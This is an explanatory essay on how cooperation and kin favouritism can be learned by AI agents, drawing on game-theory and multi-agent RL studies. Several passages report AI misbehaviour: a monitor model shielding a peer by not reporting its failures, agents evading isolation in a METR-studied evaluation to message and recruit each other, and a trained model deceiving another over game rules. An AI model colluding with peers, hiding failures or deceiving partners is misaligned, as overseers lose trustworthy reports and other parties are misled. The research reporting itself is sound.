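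A parent and its offspring had nearly identical weights, so their relatedness r was close to 1, and Hamilton's rule favoured feeding whenever the food was worth more to the infant than to the parent. The researchers increased this difference by giving infants less energy from plants or by making them often fail to eat or move. In the harsher settings, infants that received food outlived the others by a wider margin, and agents fed one another more often. Parents also gave their own offspring a larger share of the food than expected from how often they faced them.

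The estimated benefit of being fed explained only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding. The estimate also overstates the benefit, because an infant that dies early has less time to receive food.

The researchers then tested how recognition and nearness helped food reach kin. In one set of runs, agents could no longer see which infants were their own. In another, newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much agents fed their offspring, but random birthplaces weakened it considerably more. Nearness therefore mattered more than recognition, as it does for animals that help whoever lives close by.

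This experiment shows that kin selection can act on neural networks when they reproduce, a step that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. Feeding an infant brought the parent no reward that could reinforce the behavior, which spread only because the surviving infant carried the weights that had produced it. A policy gradient that credited each agent with its own energy would have reinforced eating and discouraged feeding, even if every neighbor had been a copy of the agent. Developers could get closer to the evolutionary process by breeding networks and keeping the ones whose copies did best together. Training one network by gradient descent involves no competition between lineages.

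### How much reward agents need to share

Games with more players and many steps have no single b and c, so researchers estimate the necessary weight by experiment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had each agent keep a fixed fraction of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. They first trained agents with separate networks to be selfish, then gradually increased the sharing until the group did as well as it could.

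In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples that grow back only if some remain in the patch. The group's total reward was 295 when each agent kept a third of its reward and split the rest equally among the other six, and 540 when each kept 29%. An agent that keeps a third gives each of the others a ninth, so r, the weight of another agent's reward relative to its own, is 1/3. At 29%, r is 0.4. The threshold for r therefore lies between 1/3 and 0.4.

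In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents take time away from harvesting to clean a river, the threshold was between 0.4 and 0.5. In a recorded game after training with shared rewards, one agent spent all its time cleaning. It earned reward only from the apples that others collected, much as a sterile worker ant passes on its genes only through the queen's offspring.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or mushrooms that rewarded everyone. Sharing rewards didn't improve the group's results. The game turned out not to be a dilemma, because eating the shared kind made more of them grow, which benefited even a selfish agent in the long run. Agents didn't learn this in training unless the researchers added players gradually. Agents that fail to cooperate therefore don't always need a stake in one another's rewards.

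Guo and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in their nine games, and one of these, Coins, is simple enough to compare with Hamilton's rule. Each of two players gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other loses 2. A player who leaves such a coin gives up 1 and saves the other player 2, and the other may also pick it up later for another 1. So c/b is between 1/3 and 1/2. Average returns were 39 without sharing, 93 at a weight of 0.25, 162 at 0.5 and 164 at 1. Returns therefore jumped to nearly the best possible between weights of 0.25 and 0.5, about where Hamilton's rule predicts.

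The necessary weight varied a lot between games. A weight of 0.25 was enough in a mining game where several agents had to dig for gold together, but a weight of 1 was needed in a game where agents had to trust others with gifts and in an open version of Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues found a much lower threshold for Commons Harvest, perhaps because they used a different map, training procedure and criterion for success.

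More sharing isn't always better. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues got an average return of 1,780 with a weight of 0.5 but only 970 with a common reward. They suggest that a common reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, since everyone's reward rises whenever anyone picks an apple. It also lets lazy agents benefit from others' work without contributing. Willis and colleagues also got their best results with partial sharing rather than a team reward.

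### The four tests

Shared reward reinforces costly help. If an agent's training reward includes half of its partner's reward (r = 1/2), giving up 1 so that the partner receives 3 raises the agent's training reward by 0.5. Shared parameters reinforce such help only if the update counts every copy's reward, although repeated play may produce cooperation for other reasons.

It is much less clear that either one creates a motive. An agent in Rosseau and colleagues' first experiment is a table with two numbers for each opponent. It can't see the opponent's payoff, so it couldn't respond if an opponent suddenly needed more help. The networks that Taylor-Davies and colleagues evolved can react to an infant in front of them but can't remember it once it is out of sight. A larger network trained with shared rewards in many different situations would do better if it could work out what benefits its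 partner. That knowledge is part of what it would need to care about the partner, but it could also use it just to increase its own reward.

Humans benefit only if training gives weight to their welfare. None of these experiments includes a human, and a rule based on similar genes or parameters would give human welfare a weight of zero. The gradient on costly help for a person would then be −c, no matter how generously the agents treated each other. A developer could give people's welfare a weight of 1 or more, but would first have to measure that welfare. This is harder in a conversation than in a game, because a game defines every player's payoff and a conversation provides at best a rating from the user.

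Weng and Lee measured cooperation over 5,000 steps after switching off learning, so cooperative habits can outlast training if the weights and setting stay the same. Further training can remove them. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues' agents harvested with restraint in groups of two to four, even without reward sharing. As the researchers added players and continued training, each agent bore less of the loss from its own overharvesting, and by five players the agents were stripping the patches bare.

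## Whether AI systems favour their own copies, and where that leaves humans

If training gave a model something like a feeling for kin, its copies would benefit. By Hamilton's rule, the model would never give up anything for people, because they share none of its weights. But the rule also applied to our ancestors, and people often help strangers, so such a model might still make sacrifices for people.

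### Kin recognition and its errors

Animals can't inspect one another's genes, so they rely on cues to recognise kin. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chicks in its nest are nearly always its own.

Suppose four in five of an animal's neighbours are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, so average relatedness is 0.4. With b = 3 and c = 1, an animal that helps every neighbour gains an average of 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 each time, counting relatives' offspring as Hamilton did. Selection therefore favours helping everyone over helping no one, even though a fifth of the help goes to unrelated neighbours.

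An animal that could recognise its siblings and help only them would gain 0.5 from each sibling, or 0.4 per neighbour on average. The extra 0.2 comes from not helping strangers. If recognising siblings has drawbacks that outweigh this gain, such as needing a larger brain or causing the animal to neglect some real siblings, selection will favour helping everyone. Kindness to strangers can therefore survive as a by-product of kin selection while recognition is difficult, but it could disappear if recognition becomes easier.

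If Anyone Builds It similarly suggests that, in humans, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together into general goodwill because they evolved before our ancestors were clever enough to solve the same problems by explicit reasoning. The book imagines aliens who calculate kinship exactly and so would not have needed such a blunt feeling. Its supplement also mentions an old science fiction idea that aliens as closely related as ants in a colony would cooperate well with each other and have no empathy for us. It says there is some justification for this, because such aliens would not need a general sense of allyship. Copies of a model are even more alike than ants in a colony.

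The idea that human kindness comes from imprecise recognition of relatives is a guess, and it explains only part of that kindness. The same supplement notes that neither chimpanzees nor many early human societies were very universalist. Neither could measure relatedness exactly, so imprecise recognition can't have been enough to produce concern for all of humanity. The supplement attributes much of this concern to culture, including the Christian belief that all people have equal status before God.

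### Where a model would draw the line

In principle, AI systems could avoid the warbler's mistake. An engineer can compare two sets of weights number by number, and a developer can truthfully tell a model that it is talking to a copy of itself. Without such help, a model in a conversation has only its partner's text to go on, so it must rely on cues, as the warbler does.

Researchers disagree about how well models can recognise their own text. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes two conflicting studies from 2024. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. Tim Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answer from a set and found no consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to choose the best answer regardless of its source.

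Language models learn to write from human text, and they share much of their vocabulary and many of their professed values with the people who wrote it. If a model learned to treat whoever resembled it in these ways as kin, it might help many humans too.

Whether a model learns to favour its own copies depends partly on who it meets in training. Suppose it trains under a team reward, and helping gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper. If every partner is a copy, a rule of helping copies and a rule of helping anyone both earn 2 per encounter, so which one the model learns depends on which it leaned towards beforehand.

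If one partner in five is an outsider whose reward doesn't count, helping everyone earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 on average, while helping only copies earns 1.6. Training then favours using any cue that separates copies from outsiders. A network that already predicts text well might easily find one, perhaps a turn of phrase or a way of formatting messages. The mistakes that may have helped make humans kind would be easier for training to remove than they were for evolution.

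The developer could instead count outsiders' rewards fully. Helping anyone would then earn 2, while helping only copies would earn 1.6. This would protect humans if the outsiders were people, or good enough stand-ins for them. But the model would then be kind to people because the developer chose to reward it for that, and the resemblance between people and the model would no longer matter much.

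Resemblance would also be a poor basis for treating everyone kindly. A model that judged resemblance by language would do least for people whose languages are rare in its training data. If it judged by values, it would favour people who agreed with it. Either way, infants might receive no kindness, because they have neither language nor opinions.

### Games against a named copy

Long and Teplica tested whether models treat a partner differently when they believe it is a copy. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. For each point a model contributed, it therefore lost 0.2 points and its partner gained 0.8. A player that cared about its partner's points more than a quarter as much as its own should contribute everything.

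The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave a neutral group only the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games.

In the first study, the researchers repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round and asked for the model's reasoning. In the second, they reworded the instructions, left out the reminders and asked only for a number. The table shows the average change in a model's contribution when it was told it was playing itself.

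| Model | Both told to value the collective: first study | Second study | Both told to be selfish: first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

A model that favoured its copies should have given more to a supposed copy under either instruction. In the first study, models gave less under the collective instruction and more under the selfish one. The largest difference for any pairing was about 4 points out of 10. In the second study, no average difference reached 1.3 points, and some changed sign.

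The reminders may have distorted the first study. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning sometimes mentioned them, and in one game it counted seven reminders and interpreted them as emphasising competition.

A third study used real copies, with four instances of the same model playing together for 50 games under each instruction. The researchers again varied whether they told the models this. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more when told, whereas Llama 4 gave significantly less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

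Even the increases in contributions don't require concern for copies. Each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if both keep everything, so a selfish player that expects its copy to choose as it does will contribute. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were responding to what they knew of their own abilities, because some reasoned that both players were AIs with similar reasoning capabilities. They suggest that models with the collective instruction may have been wary of being exploited.

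A better test of concern would let a model divide points between itself and a recipient that makes no choices, so the model would have nothing to predict. The recipient could be a copy, a different model or a person. These experiments never included a human partner, real or supposed, so they don't show whether people would fare worse than copies.

### Cooperation with unnamed players

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including ten that measured cooperation, such as versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In earlier experiments, people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

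Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against copies of themselves and against each of the others. Affonso found that most cooperated with copies about as much as with other models, or more. The instructions referred only to "another player", so the models had no direct way of knowing when they faced a copy, and what looks like kin favouritism may be something else.

Ordinary reciprocity could produce the same gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner had defected. If it responds only to its partner's last move, it will cooperate in about 6% of rounds with a partner that cooperates 2% of the time, and in about 37% with one that cooperates half the time. A moderately cooperative model will therefore do worse with habitual defectors than with its own copies, even if it can't recognise either.

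Identical weights didn't guarantee cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time overall, even though its opponents included its own copies. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation, which suggests that differences in training matter a great deal. Even so, cooperation could change quickly between models from the same developer. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

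Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models only against simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move, so the most cooperative models weren't playing copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the final round, when it had nothing to gain from future cooperation. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that it failed to reason from the fact that the game was ending. He also ran each matchup only once. Still, a disposition to cooperate that extends to such simple programs doesn't depend on shared weights.

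### Favouring AI text and AI peers

Favouritism could also show up outside games. A 2023 study by Yiqi Liu and colleagues, cited by Long and Teplica, found that language models used as judges preferred summaries they had written themselves. Panickssery and colleagues then found that this preference grew with a model's ability to recognise its own text, even when people would have rated the summaries similarly. A model may favour writing that resembles its own without any concern for who wrote it, but a person whose work competes with the model's would be at the same disadvantage either way.

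A model could also protect other AI systems from human oversight. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reported on research led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Song warned that oversight breaks down if a model assigned to monitor a peer protects it by not reporting its failures. Some critics replied that the experiment's design might explain the result, since the models could have recognised the simulation. A "peer" also need not be a copy, so protecting one would suggest solidarity among AI systems more than kinship.

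The same ambiguity arises outside designed experiments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied one such case in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep agents isolated during an evaluation, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, in order to gain information for the "collective". In several cases the agent crashed or ended its own run, so it could not use what the others learned. METR also described the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers". The evaluation used several models, so those peers were not necessarily copies.

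It is hard to judge how much the agents gave up by helping, because an agent whose task is already hopeless loses little by ending its run. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others with little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score to lose and that its help would save hundreds.

METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) say in *Alignment by Socialization* that the observations do not establish how the agents acquired it. An online post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, compares two explanations. If training had rewarded agents for their group's success, their sacrifices should depend on how much they estimate the group would benefit. If they had instead learned to follow instructions left by other agents, their sacrifices should depend on orders and pressure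 from recruiters.

The post finds some evidence for both explanations. Many costly sacrifices went through recruiters, but agents made some early ones on their own initiative and gave explicitly altruistic reasons for them. One agent that still had a score to protect weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and backed out. Only the first explanation resembles kin selection through shared reward. In either case, the agents were helping other agents through a channel that the evaluators had not authorised.

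## How reciprocity can be learned by gradient descent

Unrelated animals can also gain by helping one another if they meet again. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour costly help between non-relatives if each helps those who return the favour and stops helping those who don't. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton modelled this idea, called direct reciprocity, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategy they made famous, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

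Direct reciprocity requires no shared genes, and an AI agent could practise it without sharing weights or rewards with its partner, as long as the partner can help it in return.

### When repayment makes help worthwhile

Let w be the chance, after each round, that the same two players meet for another. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant defection if

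(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed 1/3. At w = 1/2 the players meet twice on average, so cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 3. At w = 0.2 they meet 1.25 times, and cooperating earns only 2.5.

Written as wb > c, this is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

The condition shows that reciprocity can survive once established, but not how it begins. At w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 20 with another tit-for-tat player and −1 with a defector, while a defector earns 3 with a tit-for-tat player and 0 with another defector. If pairing is random, tit-for-tat does better than defection only when more than 1 in 18 players use it. Constant defection is also stable, since a lone reciprocator among defectors loses c and gets nothing back.

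In reinforcement learning, the discount factor plays the role of w by making a reward one round later count for slightly less than a reward now. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a discount factor of 0.96 and payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, so reciprocity was worthwhile by a wide margin over the threshold of 1/2. Agents that learned in the ordinary way still ended up defecting.

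### Why ordinary learners defect

Let g be the probability that agent 1 cooperates after agent 2 has cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after agent 2 has defected. Tit-for-tat has a g of 1, and an agent that ignores the past has a g of 0. When agent 2 cooperates, it loses c now and raises agent 1's chance of cooperating next time by g, which is worth wbg to agent 2. Agent 2 therefore gains from cooperating only if wbg > c. If the game is long enough that w is close to 1, and b = 3 and c = 1, g must exceed about 1/3.

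Agents that start from random weights have no particular tendency to reciprocate, so g is around 0 and both learn to cooperate less. Neither has an incentive to raise its own g. To do so, agent 1 would have to cooperate more often after agent 2 cooperated, which costs c each time. It would gain later, once training had adjusted agent 2's weights to the new incentive and agent 2 cooperated more. The ordinary policy gradient leaves out this gain because it treats agent 2's weights as fixed when calculating the effect of changing agent 1's. Agent 1 can therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, but it can't learn to make its partner cooperate.

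Researchers call agents that learn this way naive learners. In 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners ended up defecting regardless of what had happened in the previous round. They received 0.02 per round on a scale where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

Naive learning sometimes produces cooperation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 result by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, whose agents started with optimistic estimates of their rewards and played against copies of themselves. The agents learned Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats a move that earned a high reward and otherwise switches. But this depended on favorable starting estimates, so it gives little assurance that naive learners will cooperate.

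### Anticipating the other agent's learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule itself. Their method, LOLA, calculates agent 1's reward as it would be after agent 2 had taken one learning step:

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η × (gradient of V2 with respect to θ2)

Here θ1 and θ2 are the two agents' weights, V1 and V2 are their expected rewards, and η is agent 2's step size. Agent 1's update gains an extra term, which is η multiplied by two factors: how much agent 1 would benefit from a change in agent 2's weights, and how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

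For example, agent 1 might have g = 0 and play a very long game with b = 3 and c = 1 against an agent 2 that cooperates half the time. Raising g makes agent 1 cooperate more in half of the rounds, so the ordinary gradient on g is −0.5. The gradient on agent 2's cooperation is 3g − 1, which rises by 3 for each unit of g, and each unit of extra cooperation by agent 2 raises agent 1's payoff by 3. The extra term is therefore 3 × 3 × η = 9η, and LOLA increases g if η is greater than about 0.06. In a one-shot game, agent 1 has no chance to respond, so agent 2's gradient is −1 whatever agent 1 does, and the extra term is zero.

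Pairs of LOLA agents earned 0.94 per round, compared with 0.02 for pairs of naive learners. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that the LOLA agents were playing tit-for-tat at 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The probability was 66.4% when the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner earned 0.46, far more than it would have earned against another naive learner.

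*COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent calculates as if its co-player were naive, which is false when the co-player also uses LOLA. A LOLA agent also needs the other agent's weights. When Foerster and colleagues' agents had to infer those weights from behaviour in a coin-collecting game, the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour fell from about 80% to about 60%.

Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment needs no imagined learning step. It assumes that a co-player takes an action more often the more reward the action brings it, so an agent can influence its co-player by changing what the co-player's actions earn. The method works through advantages. An action's advantage is the amount by which its reward, including later reward, exceeds the average in that situation. Ordinary policy gradient weights each action by the agent's own advantage, A1(t) in round t. Advantage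 Alignment uses this weight instead:

A1(t) + βγ × [γA1(t − 1) + γ²A1(t − 2) + …] × A2(t)

The bracket adds up how well the game has gone for agent 1, with recent rounds counting most. A2(t) is agent 2's advantage from the present round, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The extra term reinforces actions that benefit agent 2 if the game has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has gone badly.

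Take b = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, with both agents cooperating half the time at first. The average payoff is 1. Cooperating now gives agent 1 an average advantage of −0.5 and agent 2 an average advantage of +1.5, so ordinary policy gradient would weight cooperation by −0.5 whatever had happened before. After one earlier round, Advantage Alignment gives:

| Previous round | Agent 1's advantage in that round | Extra term | Total weight on cooperating now |
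|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Only agent 2 cooperated | +2 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Only agent 1 cooperated | −2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

Agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates and less likely after agent 2 defects, which is tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found that their trained agents closely resembled tit-for-tat players. They also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term is a product of the two agents' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to more than two agents by summing this product over all co-players. Training requires access to everyone's rewards, but the finished agents don't need it.

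### From extortion to cooperation

Methods like these are called opponent shaping. An agent that can shape its co-player need not be generous to it. Agent 1 needs a g only slightly above 1/3 to make cooperating worthwhile for agent 2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates 40% of the time after agent 2 has cooperated and never after agent 2 has defected. In a long game, agent 2 earns 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 per round by always cooperating and nothing by always defecting. When agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 earns 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 per round. Game theorists call this extortion, following work by William Press and Freeman Dyson in 2012.

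Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each per round. The researchers then trained one agent on its total reward over a series of five games, while its naive co-player updated its weights between games. The first agent came to earn 3.96 per round, while its co-player earned 0.10, less than constant defection would have guaranteed. The agents cooperated only after the researchers changed the first agent's payoffs so that it earned more from mutual cooperation than from any other outcome.

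*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when paired with each other, because each faced a co-player that made cooperation worthwhile. This result required naive learners. In groups made up only of agents trained to shape others' learning, mutual defection persisted because no agent saw a co-player's learning respond to its actions.

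In a Google study, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without a special class of naive learners. Their agents were small recurrent networks that could take in the whole history of a game, and they played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents received no information about which kind of opponent they faced. Both training methods that the researchers tried, one of them a standard policy gradient method, led to cooperation between the learning agents.

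They then took the process apart in three steps:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy from the first rounds and to switch to the best response. Its weights stayed the same during a game, but its behaviour adapted much as a naive learner's does over many games.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever paid, the new agent learned to extort it.
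3. They set two extorting agents against each other. Within a game, each pushed the other towards cooperating more. The weight updates then reinforced this cooperation until it became the agents' usual behaviour.

In two altered set-ups the agents ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. The agent then had no need to adapt during the game, and a co-player could no longer draw it into cooperating. In the other, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so the agents never learned to adapt. The first result shows that cooperation between learners depended on their not knowing whom they were playing. There is a parallel in kin selection, where help for strangers can survive only while animals recognise relatives poorly.

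With the standard training method, some pairs of extorting agents first moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection.

### Language models that learn to be greedy

The small networks in most of these studies were trained from scratch. Language models already have habits from human text and preference training, and those habits might keep them cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games of ten rounds each.

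The first game was a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. The prompt called the moves A and B and didn't name the game, so that the models couldn't recall it. In the second game, two players divided hats, books and balls, which could be worth 1 to one player and 10 to the other. Both knew the values, and each stated how many items it wanted. If the claims exceeded the supply, each player received a share in proportion to its claim.

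The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10, and the other valued each at 1. The players exchanged one message each and then claimed coins. If the player with the winning hand takes all the coins each round, each player averages 50 per round over time. If both claim all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so the average is 27.5.

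Piche and colleagues first trained each model in the ordinary way, playing against itself and learning from its own payoff. Every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first earned more than they would have by always defecting, but they drifted towards greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then claimed every coin.

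Greedy training also taught a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to deceive and exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers kept fixed and ran with low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model gave in.

With Advantage Alignment, the same Qwen model usually learned to cooperate. The researchers also had it play some of its games against earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned 2.96 per round with itself, out of a possible 3, but only 1 when they left out the extra term. They also trained a version on the sum of both players' rewards, an arrangement with a relatedness of 1. The results in Trust-and-Split show how the methods differ:

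| Training | Average payoff with itself | Payoff against greedy agents | Greedy agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did best together, but greedy agents took advantage of them. Reciprocating agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues froze a reciprocating agent and trained a new agent against it on the new agent's own reward, the new agent learned to cooperate.

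Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play. The cooperative results come from a single family of models. When the researchers tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, without adjusting its settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate through ordinary training, because they already adapt within a conversation. The greedy models don't refute this, since they played only against themselves, and Weis and colleagues' models also learned to defect when they trained without fixed strategies. Adding earlier versions of the same model prevented greed only when the researchers also used the extra term, but these opponents vary much less than random strategies do.

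### A motive or a strategy

A cooperative move lowers the agent's payoff by c in that round, so learned reciprocity counts as costly help. Opponent shaping reinforces these moves because they lead to later cooperation, whereas ordinary training usually discourages them.

A disposition to reciprocate can last while a model's weights stay fixed, as Piche and colleagues' frozen agent showed, but further training could remove it. Ordinary training on a model's own payoff eroded the cooperative habits that the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models initially showed in the prisoner's dilemma, and it could erode reciprocity too.

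All the co-players in these experiments were AI systems or simple programs. A person could take their place if the model could recognise and remember that person, and if the person could reward the model's help or withdraw their own. If someone uses a model only once, w is 0, so a pure reciprocator would give up nothing for them unless its reputation with others was at stake. It would also give least to people who can't return its help.

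Whether reciprocity amounts to a motive is harder to judge. In people it often involves one. Trivers suggested that selection shaped friendship, gratitude and guilt to manage the exchange of favours, and these feelings can be as sincere as a parent's love. Foerster and colleagues wrote that LOLA agents "cooperate out of self-interest", but this describes how the learning rule works. Each agent in their prisoner's dilemma consisted of five probabilities and was too simple to have self-interest or affection, whereas a language model has far more capacity for either.

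The best available evidence on whether reciprocating models act from strategy or care is how they treat partners that never retaliate. In the game with hats, books and balls, two Advantage Alignment agents earned about 110 each. Against a program that always cooperated, the trained agent earned 134 and the program earned 103. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agent earned 44.9 against unconditionally cooperative models, which earned 37.1. It took more than its share when it could do so without punishment, which suggests strategy more than care. In the prisoner's dilemma it did cooperate with a program that always cooperated, but so would an agent that merely copies its partner's last move.

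Varying the recipient's need would distinguish strategic help from help motivated by care. If the recipient's moves stayed the same, a tit-for-tat player would help just as often whether its help was worth 3 or 30 to the recipient.

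## Whether learned reciprocity extends to unfamiliar or weaker partners

Agents learn reciprocity with their training partners, but once deployed they will meet new ones. Some will have had the same training and have similar habits. Others, including people, will respond in ways the agents have never encountered. Some will be unable to repay help or to retaliate when the agents refuse it.

Even agents that trained together can fail to cooperate when regrouped if they have learned fixed roles. Suppose seven agents train together on Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and one of them ends up doing all the cleaning. If a developer then forms new groups of seven by drawing from these agents at random, with repeats allowed, about 34% of the groups, or (6/7)^7, would have no cleaner and would soon run out of apples.

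Agents from different training can fail each other even if both reciprocate. Tit-for-tat and Pavlov, which repeats whatever has just paid well, each cooperate indefinitely with themselves and with each other until someone defects by mistake. With b = 3 and c = 1, the mistake has these effects:

| Pair | After one mistaken defection | Average payoff per round from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pavlov players | Both defect once, then cooperate again | 2 |
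| Two tit-for-tat players | They take turns defecting | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat and Pavlov | Tit-for-tat defects alone, then Pavlov does, then both do, and the cycle repeats | 0.67 |

### Tests among strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced over 80 tests of how agents cope with unfamiliar co-players. Developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The test then puts those agents into the same game with "background" agents they have never met. The tested agents can respond to what they see, but their weights stay fixed.

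The tested agents outnumber the strangers in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. A universalization mode fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what happens if everyone behaves like that agent. In the Clean Up example, six of the seven agents would fail this test.

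An agent population's score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background agents. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often scored lower with strangers than agents trained on their own rewards. This fits a later finding by Piche and colleagues that greedy agents took advantage of language models trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

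*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four games for seven to sixteen players, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the background agents responded to what others did, such as one in Clean Up that cleaned the river only while other players were cleaning. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 tests they had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier method.

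The winning team used no learning. It wrote a separate program for each game, with functions for telling its own agents from the background agents. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, especially when the teams had written their rules by hand. In one video, two of a team's agents eliminate the only background agent and then share the territory.

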